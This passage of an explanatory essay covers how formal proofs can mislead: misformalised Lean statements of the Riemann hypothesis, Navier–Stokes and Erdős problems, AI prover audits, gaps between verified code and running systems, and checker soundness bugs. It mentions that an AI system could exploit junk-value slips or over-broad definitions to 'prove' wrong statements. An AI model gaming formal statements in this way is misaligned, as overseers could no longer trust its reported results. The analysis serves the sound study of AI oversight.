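    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n
```

The formal statement means only that there are arbitrarily large even numbers that are sums of two primes. To prove it, take any prime p above N and let n be p + p. Every symbol has its usual meaning, so a reader needs to know Goldbach's conjecture, not Lean's conventions, to see that the statement is weaker.

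A sound checker gives some protection against errors in the formal statement, because if an error makes the statement false, like the missing condition in Fermat, the checker will reject any attempted proof. But vacuous and watered-down statements are true, so the checker will accept correct proofs of them.

### The Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib

MathWorld's *Riemann Hypothesis* gives the usual wording: every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, and the trivial zeros are the negative even integers. The definition that Alpöge's theorem uses, which Sutherland reproduces, is about as short. It has five parts:

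| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | The statement covers every complex number s that meets the next three conditions |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | The zeta function is 0 at s |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | No natural number n makes s equal to −2(n + 1), so s is not a trivial zero |
| `s ≠ 1` | s is not the pole |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | The conclusion: the real part of s is 1/2 |

A reader needs some facts that are not on the page to approve even this much. Because ℕ starts at 0, the excluded numbers are −2, −4, −6 and so on. If ℕ started at 1, the list would begin at −4, the trivial zero at −2 would be a counterexample, and the hypothesis as stated would be false. The division in "1 / 2" also has to be division of real numbers, which it is because s.re is a real number. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so 1 / 2 would then be 0.

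The condition s ≠ 1 is there because of junk values. The zeta function has a pole at 1, where it has no value, but Lean needs one. For every s except 0, Mathlib has the formula

ζ(s) = (Λ₀(s) − 1/s − 1/(1 − s)) / (π^(−s/2) Γ(s/2)),

where Λ₀ is a function with no poles and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to complex numbers. At s = 1, the term 1/(1 − s) becomes 1/0, which Lean counts as 0. The denominator is exactly 1, and the result is about −0.98. Loeffler and Stoll report that the first version of the definition left out the condition s ≠ 1. This did no harm, because −0.98 is not 0. If the conventions had happened to give 0, the number 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and anyone could have refuted the "Riemann hypothesis" in a few lines. Loeffler and Stoll warn that an AI system could exploit a slip of this kind.

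The definition gives the correct value at the trivial zeros partly because of the same conventions. Mathlib assigns the gamma function the value 0 at its poles, which are 0, −1, −2 and so on. At s = −2 the formula therefore divides by 0 and returns 0, which is correct. At s = 0 it would also return 0, but the true value is −1/2, so the definition sets the value there separately.

Few people could tell whether such a formula is right by looking at it, but they can check it against theorems that Mathlib contains about its zeta function. One shows that ζ(s) equals the familiar sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … when the real part of s is above 1. Another shows that ζ is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard result in complex analysis, only one function away from 1 has both properties, so the two theorems fix its value at every point that the hypothesis concerns. The reader still relies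 on Mathlib's definitions of infinite sums, complex powers and derivatives, but much of the library uses those too, so an error in them would probably have caused problems elsewhere.

Even the theorem about the sum involves a convention. Lean starts the sum at n = 0 and counts the first term, 1/0^s, as 0. Mathlib also has a version that starts at 1, for readers who would rather not rely on that convention.

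The conventions do cause an error in the obvious formal statement of the extended Riemann hypothesis, a close relative that concerns the Dedekind zeta function of each number field. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations*, part of a collection of formally stated conjectures, deliberately leaves this hypothesis out. Mathlib defines Dedekind zeta functions only by their infinite sums, and Lean gives a sum the value 0 where it does not converge. Every such point would count as a zero, including points whose real part is not 1/2, so the statement would be provably false.

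People can also test a statement by what follows from it. MathWorld lists several claims that are equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, including an inequality due to Jeffrey Lagarias:

σ(n) ≤ H(n) + exp(H(n)) ln H(n) for every n ≥ 1,

where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, and H(n) is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For n = 12 the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.3. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, a Japanese news report, Sutherland also checked whether equivalent claims can be proved from Alpöge's theorem. Robin's inequality, which volunteers derived in November, is one of them. This is strong evidence. Robin's inequality concerns divisors and logarithms, and Guy Robin proved in the 1980s that it implies the hypothesis. Someone who accepts both therefore has the real Riemann hypothesis, even if something is wrong with Mathlib's zeta function.

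### Navier–Stokes with and without a force

The Riemann hypothesis has one standard meaning, so the formal statement has a clear target. The Navier–Stokes problem has several. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving it, and Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, gives the official wording. The equations describe how the velocity u and pressure p of a fluid change over time:

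∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with div u = 0.

Here ν is the viscosity, f is an outside force such as gravity, and the second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. Fefferman lists four alternatives, and proving any one settles the prize problem.

| Alternative | Space | Force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite | None | Every allowed smooth start leads to a smooth flow for all time |
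| B | Repeating | None | The same |
| C | Infinite | The prover may choose a smooth one | For some start and force, no such flow exists |
| D | Repeating | The prover may choose a smooth one | The same as C |

A and C could both be true if fluids left alone always behave smoothly but a cleverly chosen force can make one break down.

In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a singularity can form. It proves that for a fluid of any viscosity, starting at rest, there is a smooth force, acting only in a bounded region and for a limited time, that makes the fluid's speed grow without limit as time approaches 1, while its total energy stays bounded. This establishes C, and a version in repeating space establishes D.

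In OpenAI's theorem, the force f stays smooth through time 1 and afterwards, so the fluid has to produce the infinite speed by its own motion. If the force had to be smooth only before time 1, someone could pick almost any velocity field that speeds up without limit, put it into the equation, and call whatever was left over the force. The theorem would then be nearly worthless, although its formal statement would differ from the real one only in the time interval on which f is smooth.

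The wording of the prize's terms leaves little doubt that a forced blowup meets them, since C lets the prover choose a force. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* treats the question as open and takes OpenAI's decision not to claim the money as a sign of doubt, but a company may have many reasons not to claim a prize. Quanta Magazine reported that the result resolved the problem.

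OpenAI's theorem does not settle whether a fluid can blow up when nothing pushes it. In infinite space, a proof of a blowup with no force refutes A and also proves C, because zero is a smooth force. Under the official wording, either kind of proof is enough. A careful reader could have confirmed that OpenAI's formal statement matched C and still been wrong about which physical question it answered.

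### Easier versions of open problems

Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, many in short notes that allow more than one reading. In November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave a formal statement of problem 124 to Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, which returned a Lean proof. The problem starts with a set of whole numbers d for which the values of 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. For this set, the problem asks whether every large enough whole number is a sum of distinct powers of 3, distinct powers of 4 and distinct powers of 7.

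Aristotle's version allows the zeroth power of each number, which is 1. Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li had asked a harder question in a 1996 paper, in which the sums may use only higher powers and the starting numbers have no common factor. The extra 1s help a lot. If all the starting numbers are even, sums of their higher powers are always even, so no odd number can be reached without a 1. Erdős's later papers leave it unclear which version he meant, so the easier one may be a fair reading. But the harder question remained open after the proof, and someone who read only the Lean file could not have known about it.

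OpenAI's release of 722 papers in October contains many more formal statements that are weaker than the headline. Xena looks at 290 theorems in the release that come with Lean code and finds that for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who hears that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

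### How often it happens

Benchmarks for AI provers are useful for measuring misformalisation because they pair hundreds of informal problems with formal statements. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu audited published proofs from three AI provers. Their software inspects the axioms behind each proof, looks for banned proof commands, tests the negation of the statement for counterexamples, and scores how well the formal statement matches the informal one.

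They ran the axiom inspection on all 635 available proofs from two of the provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B. The problems came from miniF2F, a set of 488 school and olympiad exercises. No proof contained the placeholder `sorry`, and none used an unexpected axiom if the compiler counts as trusted. Under a stricter rule, where the compiler doesn't count as trusted, all 438 DeepSeek proofs and 186 of the 197 Kimina proofs passed. The other eleven use a command that runs compiled code instead of having the kernel check each step.

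The match scores were worse, with the audit classing 15.2% of the formal statements in DeepSeek's part of the test set as misaligned with the informal problems. The files released as proofs for the third prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, were the benchmark's own statements with `sorry` in place of proofs, so there was nothing to audit.

The 15.2% is a rough estimate. The audit used a language model that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, which measures resemblance more than meaning. Deleting "1 <" from a statement may change its meaning completely but hardly affect the score. Yang and colleagues point out that their figure is within 1.2 percentage points of the rate human experts found in an earlier study, ReForm. This is reassuring about the total, but the two methods could have flagged different statements. The figure also doesn't show how many of the errors made a problem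 easier. ReForm found that even statements written by human experts can have high error rates, up to 38.5% in one set.

AI systems now write more formal statements than anyone could check by hand. According to the notes on auto-formalization, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was trained on about a million problems that a machine had translated, and the Goedel-Prover project translated 1.64 million. Even an error rate of 1% would leave 16,400 faulty statements in the larger set. In training data, these errors may only waste effort or teach a model the wrong problem, but they would matter much more if people cited the results as theorems.

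### Short statements and long definitions

*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) gives the main reason to think that people can check whether a formal statement says what they meant. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is too long and difficult for most people to check, but the statement is short. If the proof is in Lean, the kernel can check it, and a human only has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem. Miranda sees this as a way for people to oversee AI systems that write arguments faster than anyone can read them. He grants that the translation is hard to get right and that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof, but he argues that checking a translation takes far less work than checking a proof.

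For the Riemann hypothesis he is clearly right, because the definition takes up a few lines and the proof 17 million.

But Miranda also writes that the human needs to understand the definitions and the assumptions, and these can be much longer than the statement. Sutherland provides an export of the five statements in Alpöge's theorem together with everything they depend on. It contains 51,692 declarations (definitions, lemmas and similar items) and takes up about 351 megabytes. That is less than 1% of the size of the full proof, but it is still long. Readers accept it because almost all of it is Mathlib, which other people have checked and use every day.

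More advanced subjects require more definitions. Hartnett's *The Effort to Build the Mathematical Library of the Future* describes how three mathematicians defined perfectoid spaces, which are objects from modern geometry, in Lean. They had to combine more than 3,000 definitions, with 30,000 connections between them, before they could state any theorem about these spaces.

When Mathlib lacks the definitions a statement needs, somebody has to supply them along with the statement. Xena reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, relied in November on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. A larger example is Axiom Math's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain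 the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the list.

Buzzard thinks the best evidence that this statement is correct is that Axiom Math's system managed to prove it. The proof is good evidence against some errors. If the code defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof could pass. The proof is weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad. If one entry in the list accidentally covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be true and very easy to prove. Someone still has to read the 5,600 lines, or prove further theorems that would fail if a definition were too broad, such as that each entry for a sporadic group contains exactly one group, of the known size.

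So Miranda's argument is strong for a famous problem whose terms are all defined in Mathlib, but quite weak when an AI system has written thousands of lines of new definitions as well as the proof.

### When nobody can write the specification

A software specification can easily be too weak. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list will meet it. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input.

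Sorting has a short specification because its purpose is simple. A program that calculates income tax needs a specification that lists all the tax bands, deductions and exceptions, and these also make up most of the program. Someone who cannot follow the code will have nearly as much trouble with the specification, so Miranda saves little effort by reading it instead of the code.

*Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, argues that most systems have no coherent formal specification, and that for many of them there is reason to think nobody could write one. When Galois asks for the specification of a large system, the client may produce two slides or a 7,000-page document. If the engineers find that the system doesn't match the document, the client often says that the difference doesn't matter, or that it changed that part six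 months ago.

The essay's best example is PDF, which has a well-maintained written standard and is used on a billion devices. Many PDF files break the standard, and the programs that open them repair the mistakes, each in a slightly different way. The company Galois could not classify most of the files in a large collection as good or bad. It spent several years on a formal specification that did not describe how real PDF readers behave or settle how they should.

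Galois names compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (the small cores of some operating systems) as software suited to formal specification. They have clear boundaries, and their designers and users agree about what they should do. The essay predicts that once AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will quickly verify software of this kind and then get stuck on the rest. This seems plausible, although narrower guarantees are still possible for the rest. For example, the compiler for the programming language Rust checks that ordinary programs cannot make certain memory errors. This specification fits in one sentence because it leaves out everything else the program is supposed to do.

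### Challenge files

Even with a good formal statement, a reader needs to know that the code proves that statement and not a similar one. The volunteers in November checked this using a challenge file, with the statements written out and the proofs left blank. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion on the Lean community's chat, Rute (2025) recommends preparing such files for many open problems, so that everyone has the same target before anyone announces a proof.

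A prover's files can redefine a word such as "prime", so two statements can match letter for letter and still differ in meaning. *Comparator* therefore builds the challenge and the solution separately in a sandbox, exports both with all definitions explicit, and checks that everything the statement depends on is the same in each. It then checks the axioms and passes the proof to a kernel. A reader who trusts the comparison needs to read only the challenge file and the definitions it imports.

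This also makes it harder for a prover to change the statement, as long as someone else writes the challenge file. Rute warns that the challenge can itself be misformalised. Comparator will then correctly confirm a proof of the wrong statement. In the same discussion, almost eleven months before Alpöge's proof, Elliot Glazer considered the definition of the Riemann hypothesis thoroughly scrutinised.

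Timothy Chow, another participant, thinks the formal statement of an ordinary lemma in a new preprint is considerably harder to check than that of a well-known conjecture. Many people know what the conjecture means and have a reason to check its formal version. For the lemma, there may be only the author and one referee, who has to compare the Lean statement with a sentence in the paper and may never have used Lean.

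## Whether the thing proved correct is the thing that runs

Lean accepts this theorem about the halfway point between two numbers:

```
theorem halfway (a b : ℕ) (h : a ≤ b) :
    a ≤ (a + b) / 2 ∧ (a + b) / 2 ≤ b := by omega
```

The formal statement matches what its author meant, which is that the halfway point, rounded down, never lies outside the two numbers. Suppose a programmer copies the formula into a program that stores whole numbers in 32 bits, up to a maximum of 4,294,967,295. If a and b are both 3 billion, their sum is too large. The processor drops the part that doesn't fit, so the program calculates a halfway point of 852,516,352. The theorem is still true, but it applies to whole numbers with no upper limit, which the program doesn't use.

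This is a failure of match, the premise that the formal object is the thing people will use. Someone who runs a program relies on a stack of layers, and each can depart from the one above it:

| Layer | What it is | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | What people want the program to do | They may not agree, or may not know |
| Specification | A formal statement of what it should do | It leaves out something people want |
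| Source code | What the programmer writes | It doesn't meet the specification |
| Compiler | The program that turns source code into machine code | It translates wrongly |
| Operating system and runtime | The software that supplies memory, files and network access | It behaves differently from what the program assumes |
| Hardware | The processor, memory and devices | It departs from its manual, or breaks |

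A proof usually connects two or three of these layers, most often the specification and the source code, and relies on the assumption that the others work. Palmskog, Lindner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trustworthy Verification of RISC-V Binaries Using Symbolic Execution in HolBA* that many kinds of formal verification apply to an abstract version of the program, which leaves a large gap between what is verified and what runs. Researchers have tested several verified systems to find out how much goes wrong in that gap.

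### CompCert

A compiler's front end reads the source code and works out what each expression means, its middle end rewrites the program to make it faster, and its back end produces instructions for a particular processor. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves what the program does. When outsiders began testing CompCert, the proof covered the middle end and most of the back end, but not all of the front end.

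In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that each have only one correct result. They ran each program through several compilers, and if the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tried crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. They traced 49 of the bugs to the middle end of GCC and 75 to that of LLVM, the two main open-source compilers, but found none in CompCert's middle end.

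CompCert's errors were in its unverified parts. Six were bugs in the front end that made the compiler produce wrong code. One affected a function that returns the value of `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true, but CompCert treated −1 as an unsigned number, about 4 billion, so the compiled function returned false.

Two further bugs arose in a part that the proof did cover. One PowerPC instruction has room for a number between −32,768 and 32,767, and CompCert tried to put −44,432 in it. The proof relied on a formal description of the PowerPC processor that omitted this limit, so it was valid for a processor without that limit. No wrong program resulted, because the assembler, which turns the instructions into bits, rejected the number.

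CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover conversions like the one that went wrong with −1. By early 2011, the development version was the only compiler in the study in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors, despite about six CPU-years of testing. This is strong evidence for the proof, at least for the parts of C that Csmith generates.

### Three distributed systems

A compiler reads a file and writes a file. Software that runs on several computers has to handle lost messages, full disks and machines that crash halfway through a task, so its behaviour depends much more on the layers below it than a compiler's does. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three such systems with machine-checked proofs.

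In each system the proof centres on the protocol, the rules by which the computers exchange messages and agree on a shared record. A layer of ordinary code, called the shim, connects the protocol to the network and disk. Verdi's developers were open about this layer. Lecture slides from the University of Washington, where they worked, describe the shim as thin and unverified, and list it in the trusted base along with the proof assistant, the OCaml programming language and the operating system.

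Fonseca and colleagues used code review and testing to find 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. Most were in the shims. In Chapar, for example, the proof assumed that the network never delivers a message twice, but the shim sent messages by a method that sometimes delivers duplicates. Others were in the specifications or in the tools around the proofs. One of IronFleet's tools reported that a program had passed verification when the underlying prover had crashed. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of MIT lecture notes on the paper, points out that a specification can leave open, for example, whether the system may carry out one request more than once. A system that did so could make the same bank transfer twice.

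None of the 16 bugs was in a protocol, though the researchers had searched specifically for protocol bugs for more than eight months. Faria (2017) quotes the paper on this search in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list. The researchers also looked at known bugs in unverified distributed systems and did find protocol bugs there.

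In the same discussion, Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected that this is the wrong comparison, because someone with a budget needs to know which technique produces the most reliable software for the same money. According to the Washington slides, Verdi's implementation of a protocol called Raft is about a thousand lines long, and the proof that its machines never disagree about the record takes 30,000. A team that spent as much effort on testing might also have removed most protocol bugs. Nobody ran that experiment, so the study can't settle Jones's objection, which concerns the price of the proofs and not whether they worked.

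### seL4 and its list of assumptions

seL4 is a microkernel whose job is to control which programs can use which parts of memory. It was the first operating system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. Klein (2009) gave the assumptions in one sentence: the compiler, the assembly code, the boot code, the management of caches and the hardware are correct, and "we prove everything else". The project still publishes such a list. In seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* and the project's related pages, the assumptions are roughly these:

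| Assumption | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines of hand-written ARM assembly, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct (other processors need a similar amount) |
| Boot code | The code that starts the kernel leaves it in the state where the proof begins |
| Machine interface | The functions that manage caches and address translation do what the proof expects of them |
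| Hardware | The processor and memory work correctly |
| Direct memory access | Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor don't overwrite the kernel |

Some versions of seL4 no longer require trust in the compiler. On some processors, an automatic tool now proves that the machine code does what the C code does, so a compiler error would make the proof fail. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021) announced this for RISC-V, an open processor design. According to seL4's developers, the tool works only if the user compiles the kernel at a moderate level of optimisation. Someone who raises it to gain speed is running machine code that the tool has not checked, even though the source code is the same.

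The choice of processor matters too. An older list of caveats from seL4 names only one platform, an ARMv7 chip, as having the full set of proofs. The project has since added others, but the claim "seL4 has a proof" is incomplete unless it names the configuration. The boundary between verified and unverified code is easy to find. *Which code is verified?*, a thread on the project's forum, explains that every C function in the assembled kernel file either has a proof, has an explicit assumption in place of one, or never runs. If a function is missing, the proof fails. Programmers usually mark the functions that run only at start-up with the label BOOT_CODE, so a reader can search for them.

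The seL4 developers argue that assumptions of this kind are not a weakness, because they let a reviewer concentrate on a few small, specific pieces instead of the many thousands of lines in an ordinary kernel. This is convincing for 340 lines of assembly, which a careful reviewer can read in a few days. It is less convincing for the hardware, which the list covers with the single assumption that the processor works correctly. A modern processor is more complicated than the kernel, and its design is usually secret.

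### lean-zip

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression setting, gives back exactly the original. The theorem does not cover damaged or forged files, because the compressor never produces them. It would also be true of a program that left all data unchanged, so it doesn't show that lean-zip makes data smaller.

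*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes a weekend spent trying to break the program. Its author gave a Claude agent the code and tools for fuzzing, which means running a program on enormous numbers of random or deliberately odd inputs. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not conclude the code was free of bugs and stop early. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours, executed the program 105,823,818 times and found two bugs.

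One bug lets an attacker crash the program. A ZIP archive contains a field that gives the size of the compressed data. The archive reader in lean-zip tries to allocate that much memory without checking the number against the length of the file. In a 156-byte file, this field can be set to several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), which makes the program run out of memory and stop. The standard unzip program checks the number first. Nobody had proved any theorems about lean-zip's archive reader.

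The other bug is more serious and was in Lean's runtime rather than in lean-zip. The runtime is ordinary C and C++ code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To store an array of n bytes, it calculated the space needed as 24 + n bytes, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum is 2^64 + 23, but the processor drops the 2^64 and keeps 23. The runtime could then copy an almost unlimited number of bytes into a space of about 23 bytes, overwriting whatever came next in memory. Attackers often use such heap overflows to take control of a program. A forged ZIP file could trigger this one, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

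Neither bug contradicts the theorem, because the theorem doesn't cover the archive reader or the runtime. The runtime is absent because in Lean's logic an array of bytes is a finite sequence, with no address and no adjacent memory to overwrite. The overflow happened in the physical memory that represents that sequence.

Lean (2026) released a fix on 14 April. The runtime now checks the addition and reports that it is out of memory if the sum overflows. This protects the neighbouring data but turns the overflow into a crash, so the archive reader still has to check the size.

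The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which the post presents as the remarkable result. It is a good result, but less of it is due to the theorem than it seems. Lean checks or rules out the operations that cause memory errors in C, and it does this for all ordinary Lean code, even code with no theorems about it. The archive reader, for example, had no theorems and no memory errors of its own. The theorem shows that decompression returns the right data, which the fuzzers mostly weren't testing.

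The post also shows how easily people lose track of which code has been verified. Its author at first describes the code he gave to Claude as purely verified, although it included the unverified archive reader.

### The 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote the proofs in a joint project with the verification company Theorem, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked them. All the libraries are part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software.

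Fuzzing needs a small test program that takes a string of bytes, passes it to some function in the library and reports a failure if anything goes wrong. The project turned these existing tests into specifications. That was a sensible choice, since it meant that Claude did not have to decide from scratch what each library was for. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the terms of the guarantee. For one test program P, the theorem amounts to this:

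On every input shorter than 64 MB, the compiled program P exits normally in the modelled environment, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

The modelled environment is a formal description of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with a fixed amount of memory. P is a single-threaded program that contains all the library code it needs. An assertion is a condition that the programmer wrote into the code and expects to always be true. The theorem covers every input below 64 MB, while fuzzing tries only some of them.

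It leaves out a good deal:

- Any function of the library that P never calls. The project has 239 theorems of this kind for 123 libraries, or about two each.
- Wrong answers. An image decoder that turned every photograph black would satisfy the theorem, unless an assertion happened to check the picture.
- Inputs of 64 MB or more, and machines with less memory than the model.
- Programs that run several threads at once or load the library separately, as most large applications do.
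- Other processors. Most laptops and phones use x86 or Arm chips, for which a compiler produces different machine code.
- Any difference between the modelled processor and Linux and the real ones.
- Versions that people already have installed, where Claude had to repair the library before it could prove the theorem.

Even so, the theorem covers cases that testing would probably never reach. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* lists some of the bugs Claude found along the way. One, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of almost 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. A fuzzer that tries millions of mostly short inputs has little chance of triggering it. The proofs total about 180 million lines, and a typical one has around 600,000, so people who rely on them are trusting Rocq's kernel and the short list of terms above.

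Wrong answers are probably the largest omission from a theorem about crashes, since a program can return the wrong thing without crashing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports on a different Anthropic project, which looked for logic bugs, where software breaks a rule it should follow. The researchers collected 21 known logic bugs from the database SQLite and three libraries for compression and images. Each bug changed what the program returned for some input. By writing informal correctness proofs, the model Claude Mythos 5 found all 21 when the researchers told it which rule to check, but only eight when it had to work out the rule from the source code. Much of the difficulty was therefore in knowing what the program should do, which a theorem about crashes avoids.

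### Proving the machine code

If a proof is about a compiler's output, nobody has to trust the compiler. This is why the 123 libraries' proofs are about machine code. Two other projects from the autumn of 2026 also proved results about machine code, but for more common processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof about a complete x86 program running as a Linux process, including the standard C library. Leip's reasons for working at this level are that a compiler bug can't invalidate the proof and that the same method applies to programs in any language.

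Compiler bugs remain a practical concern. Fifteen years after Csmith, Anthropic searched for logic bugs and found previously undisclosed flaws in the Rust compiler and in the part of Linux that checks whether small programs are safe to run inside the kernel.

Google DeepMind applied the approach to the encryption library of the messaging app Signal. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that AI agents first wrote Lean definitions of how Arm instructions, memory and Linux processes behave. They then produced 5.3 million lines of Lean to show that the library's machine code does what those definitions and the specification require. The team proved its theorems about one compiled copy of the library, with a little extra code around it. The article calls software with such proofs practically bulletproof, but a Signal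 user benefits directly only if the copy on the phone contains the same machine code and the app calls it in the way the specification expects. It is easy to check that the code is the same by comparing the bytes, but harder to check that the agents' definitions describe real Arm chips. CompCert's trouble with −44,432 came from this kind of definition.

FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular AI model wrote a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) explains that the system exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and the code that runs, and that the team does not guarantee that the three agree. The release includes a slow checker written in Lean, with a proof that it accepts only what the soundness theorem covers, and a fast one written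 in C++ for daily use. The two gave the same verdict on every test proof. This is good evidence that the fast checker is right, but it comes from testing rather than proof, so a user of the fast checker has a weaker guarantee than the theorem suggests.

Large systems also have connections between separately proved parts. The Ethereum Foundation examined the Lean proofs for SP1, a system for proving that a program ran correctly, and listed what they establish and what they assume. SP1 divides its work among units called chips. The proofs cover statements about individual chips, but they assume that the mechanism connecting those statements is correct, much as the proofs for the distributed systems assumed that the shims were.

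### What the proofs removed

The people who build verified systems have a good reply to all these bugs. Nobody promised that the unproved parts would work, and the proved parts did. Where researchers counted, the figures support them:

| Case | Bugs found in what the proof covers | Bugs found outside it |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert | None in the middle end | Six in the front end, and two from the description of the processor |
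| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | None in the protocols | 16 |
| lean-zip | No memory errors in the compression code | Two |

The studies don't divide these counts by lines of code or hours of searching, so the counts are not error rates. Interfaces with the network and disk might also have more bugs than the rest of a system even without a proof. The comparison with GCC and LLVM best answers that doubt. Their middle ends do the same job as CompCert's but have no proof, and the same tool found 124 bugs in them. There is a weaker comparison of this kind for the distributed systems and none for lean-zip.

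Proving that code meets a strong enough specification also rules out whole classes of error. seL4's proofs imply that the kernel's C code has no buffer overflows, null pointer dereferences or memory leaks. The specification didn't have to list these errors, because code that behaves exactly as specified can't have them.

The remaining errors are in places people can name and therefore test first. The MIT notes on the distributed systems recommend testing the specification and fuzzing the interfaces between verified and unverified code. Someone who had followed this advice with lean-zip would have started with the archive reader. A list of assumptions is just as useful to an attacker, so it improves security only if a defender acts on it.

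Some of the remaining risks can't be identified in advance. Will Wilson, the head of the testing company Antithesis, told Inc. Russia that his firm had spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests then found more defects in the code. Wilson has a commercial interest in testing, but his experience is consistent with the other cases. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4 and now run a verification company, warn in the same article that developers may feel falsely secure once AI writes the specifications too.

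Software also changes after the proof. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* uses a feature of the Monad blockchain, written by the blockchain's own developers, to show what a proof can miss when the implementation diverges from the model used in the proof. A proof about machine code applies only to one exact file, and any update produces a new file. Inc. Russia reports that Apple updates its verified cryptographic library cautiously because each audit takes so long. Claude wrote new proofs for the libraries it repaired, and the whole project took a few weeks. If that becomes routine, developers could prove each release again before shipping it.

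## Whether the checker can be trusted, and what a second checker adds

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 3, this gives 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved the conjecture.

On 25 July 2026, the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, with no `sorry`, that the conjecture is false. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a slightly old copy of nanoda, one of the checkers that volunteers later ran on the Riemann hypothesis. But the proof was invalid because it exploited a bug in the kernel, so soundness, the premise that a checker accepts only valid certificates, had failed.

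### How one false proof leads to all the others

Logicians write False for a statement that has no proof. If a checker accepts a proof of False, it will accept a proof of anything. In arithmetic, for example, if 0 = 1, then adding 4 to both sides gives 4 = 5, so 2 + 2 = 5. For other statements, suppose a checker has accepted a proof of some statement P and a proof that P is false, and let Q be any statement.

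1. P is true, so "P or Q" is true.
2. P is false, so "P or Q" can only be true because Q is.
3. Therefore Q is true.

Ordinary proofs use the same rules, so a checker can't simply forbid them. In Lean the argument takes one line:

```
theorem last_prime (h : False) :
    ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ ∀ q > p, ¬ q.Prime := h.elim
```

This theorem is valid. It means that if False has a proof, h, then there is a largest prime. It does no harm as long as nobody can supply h.

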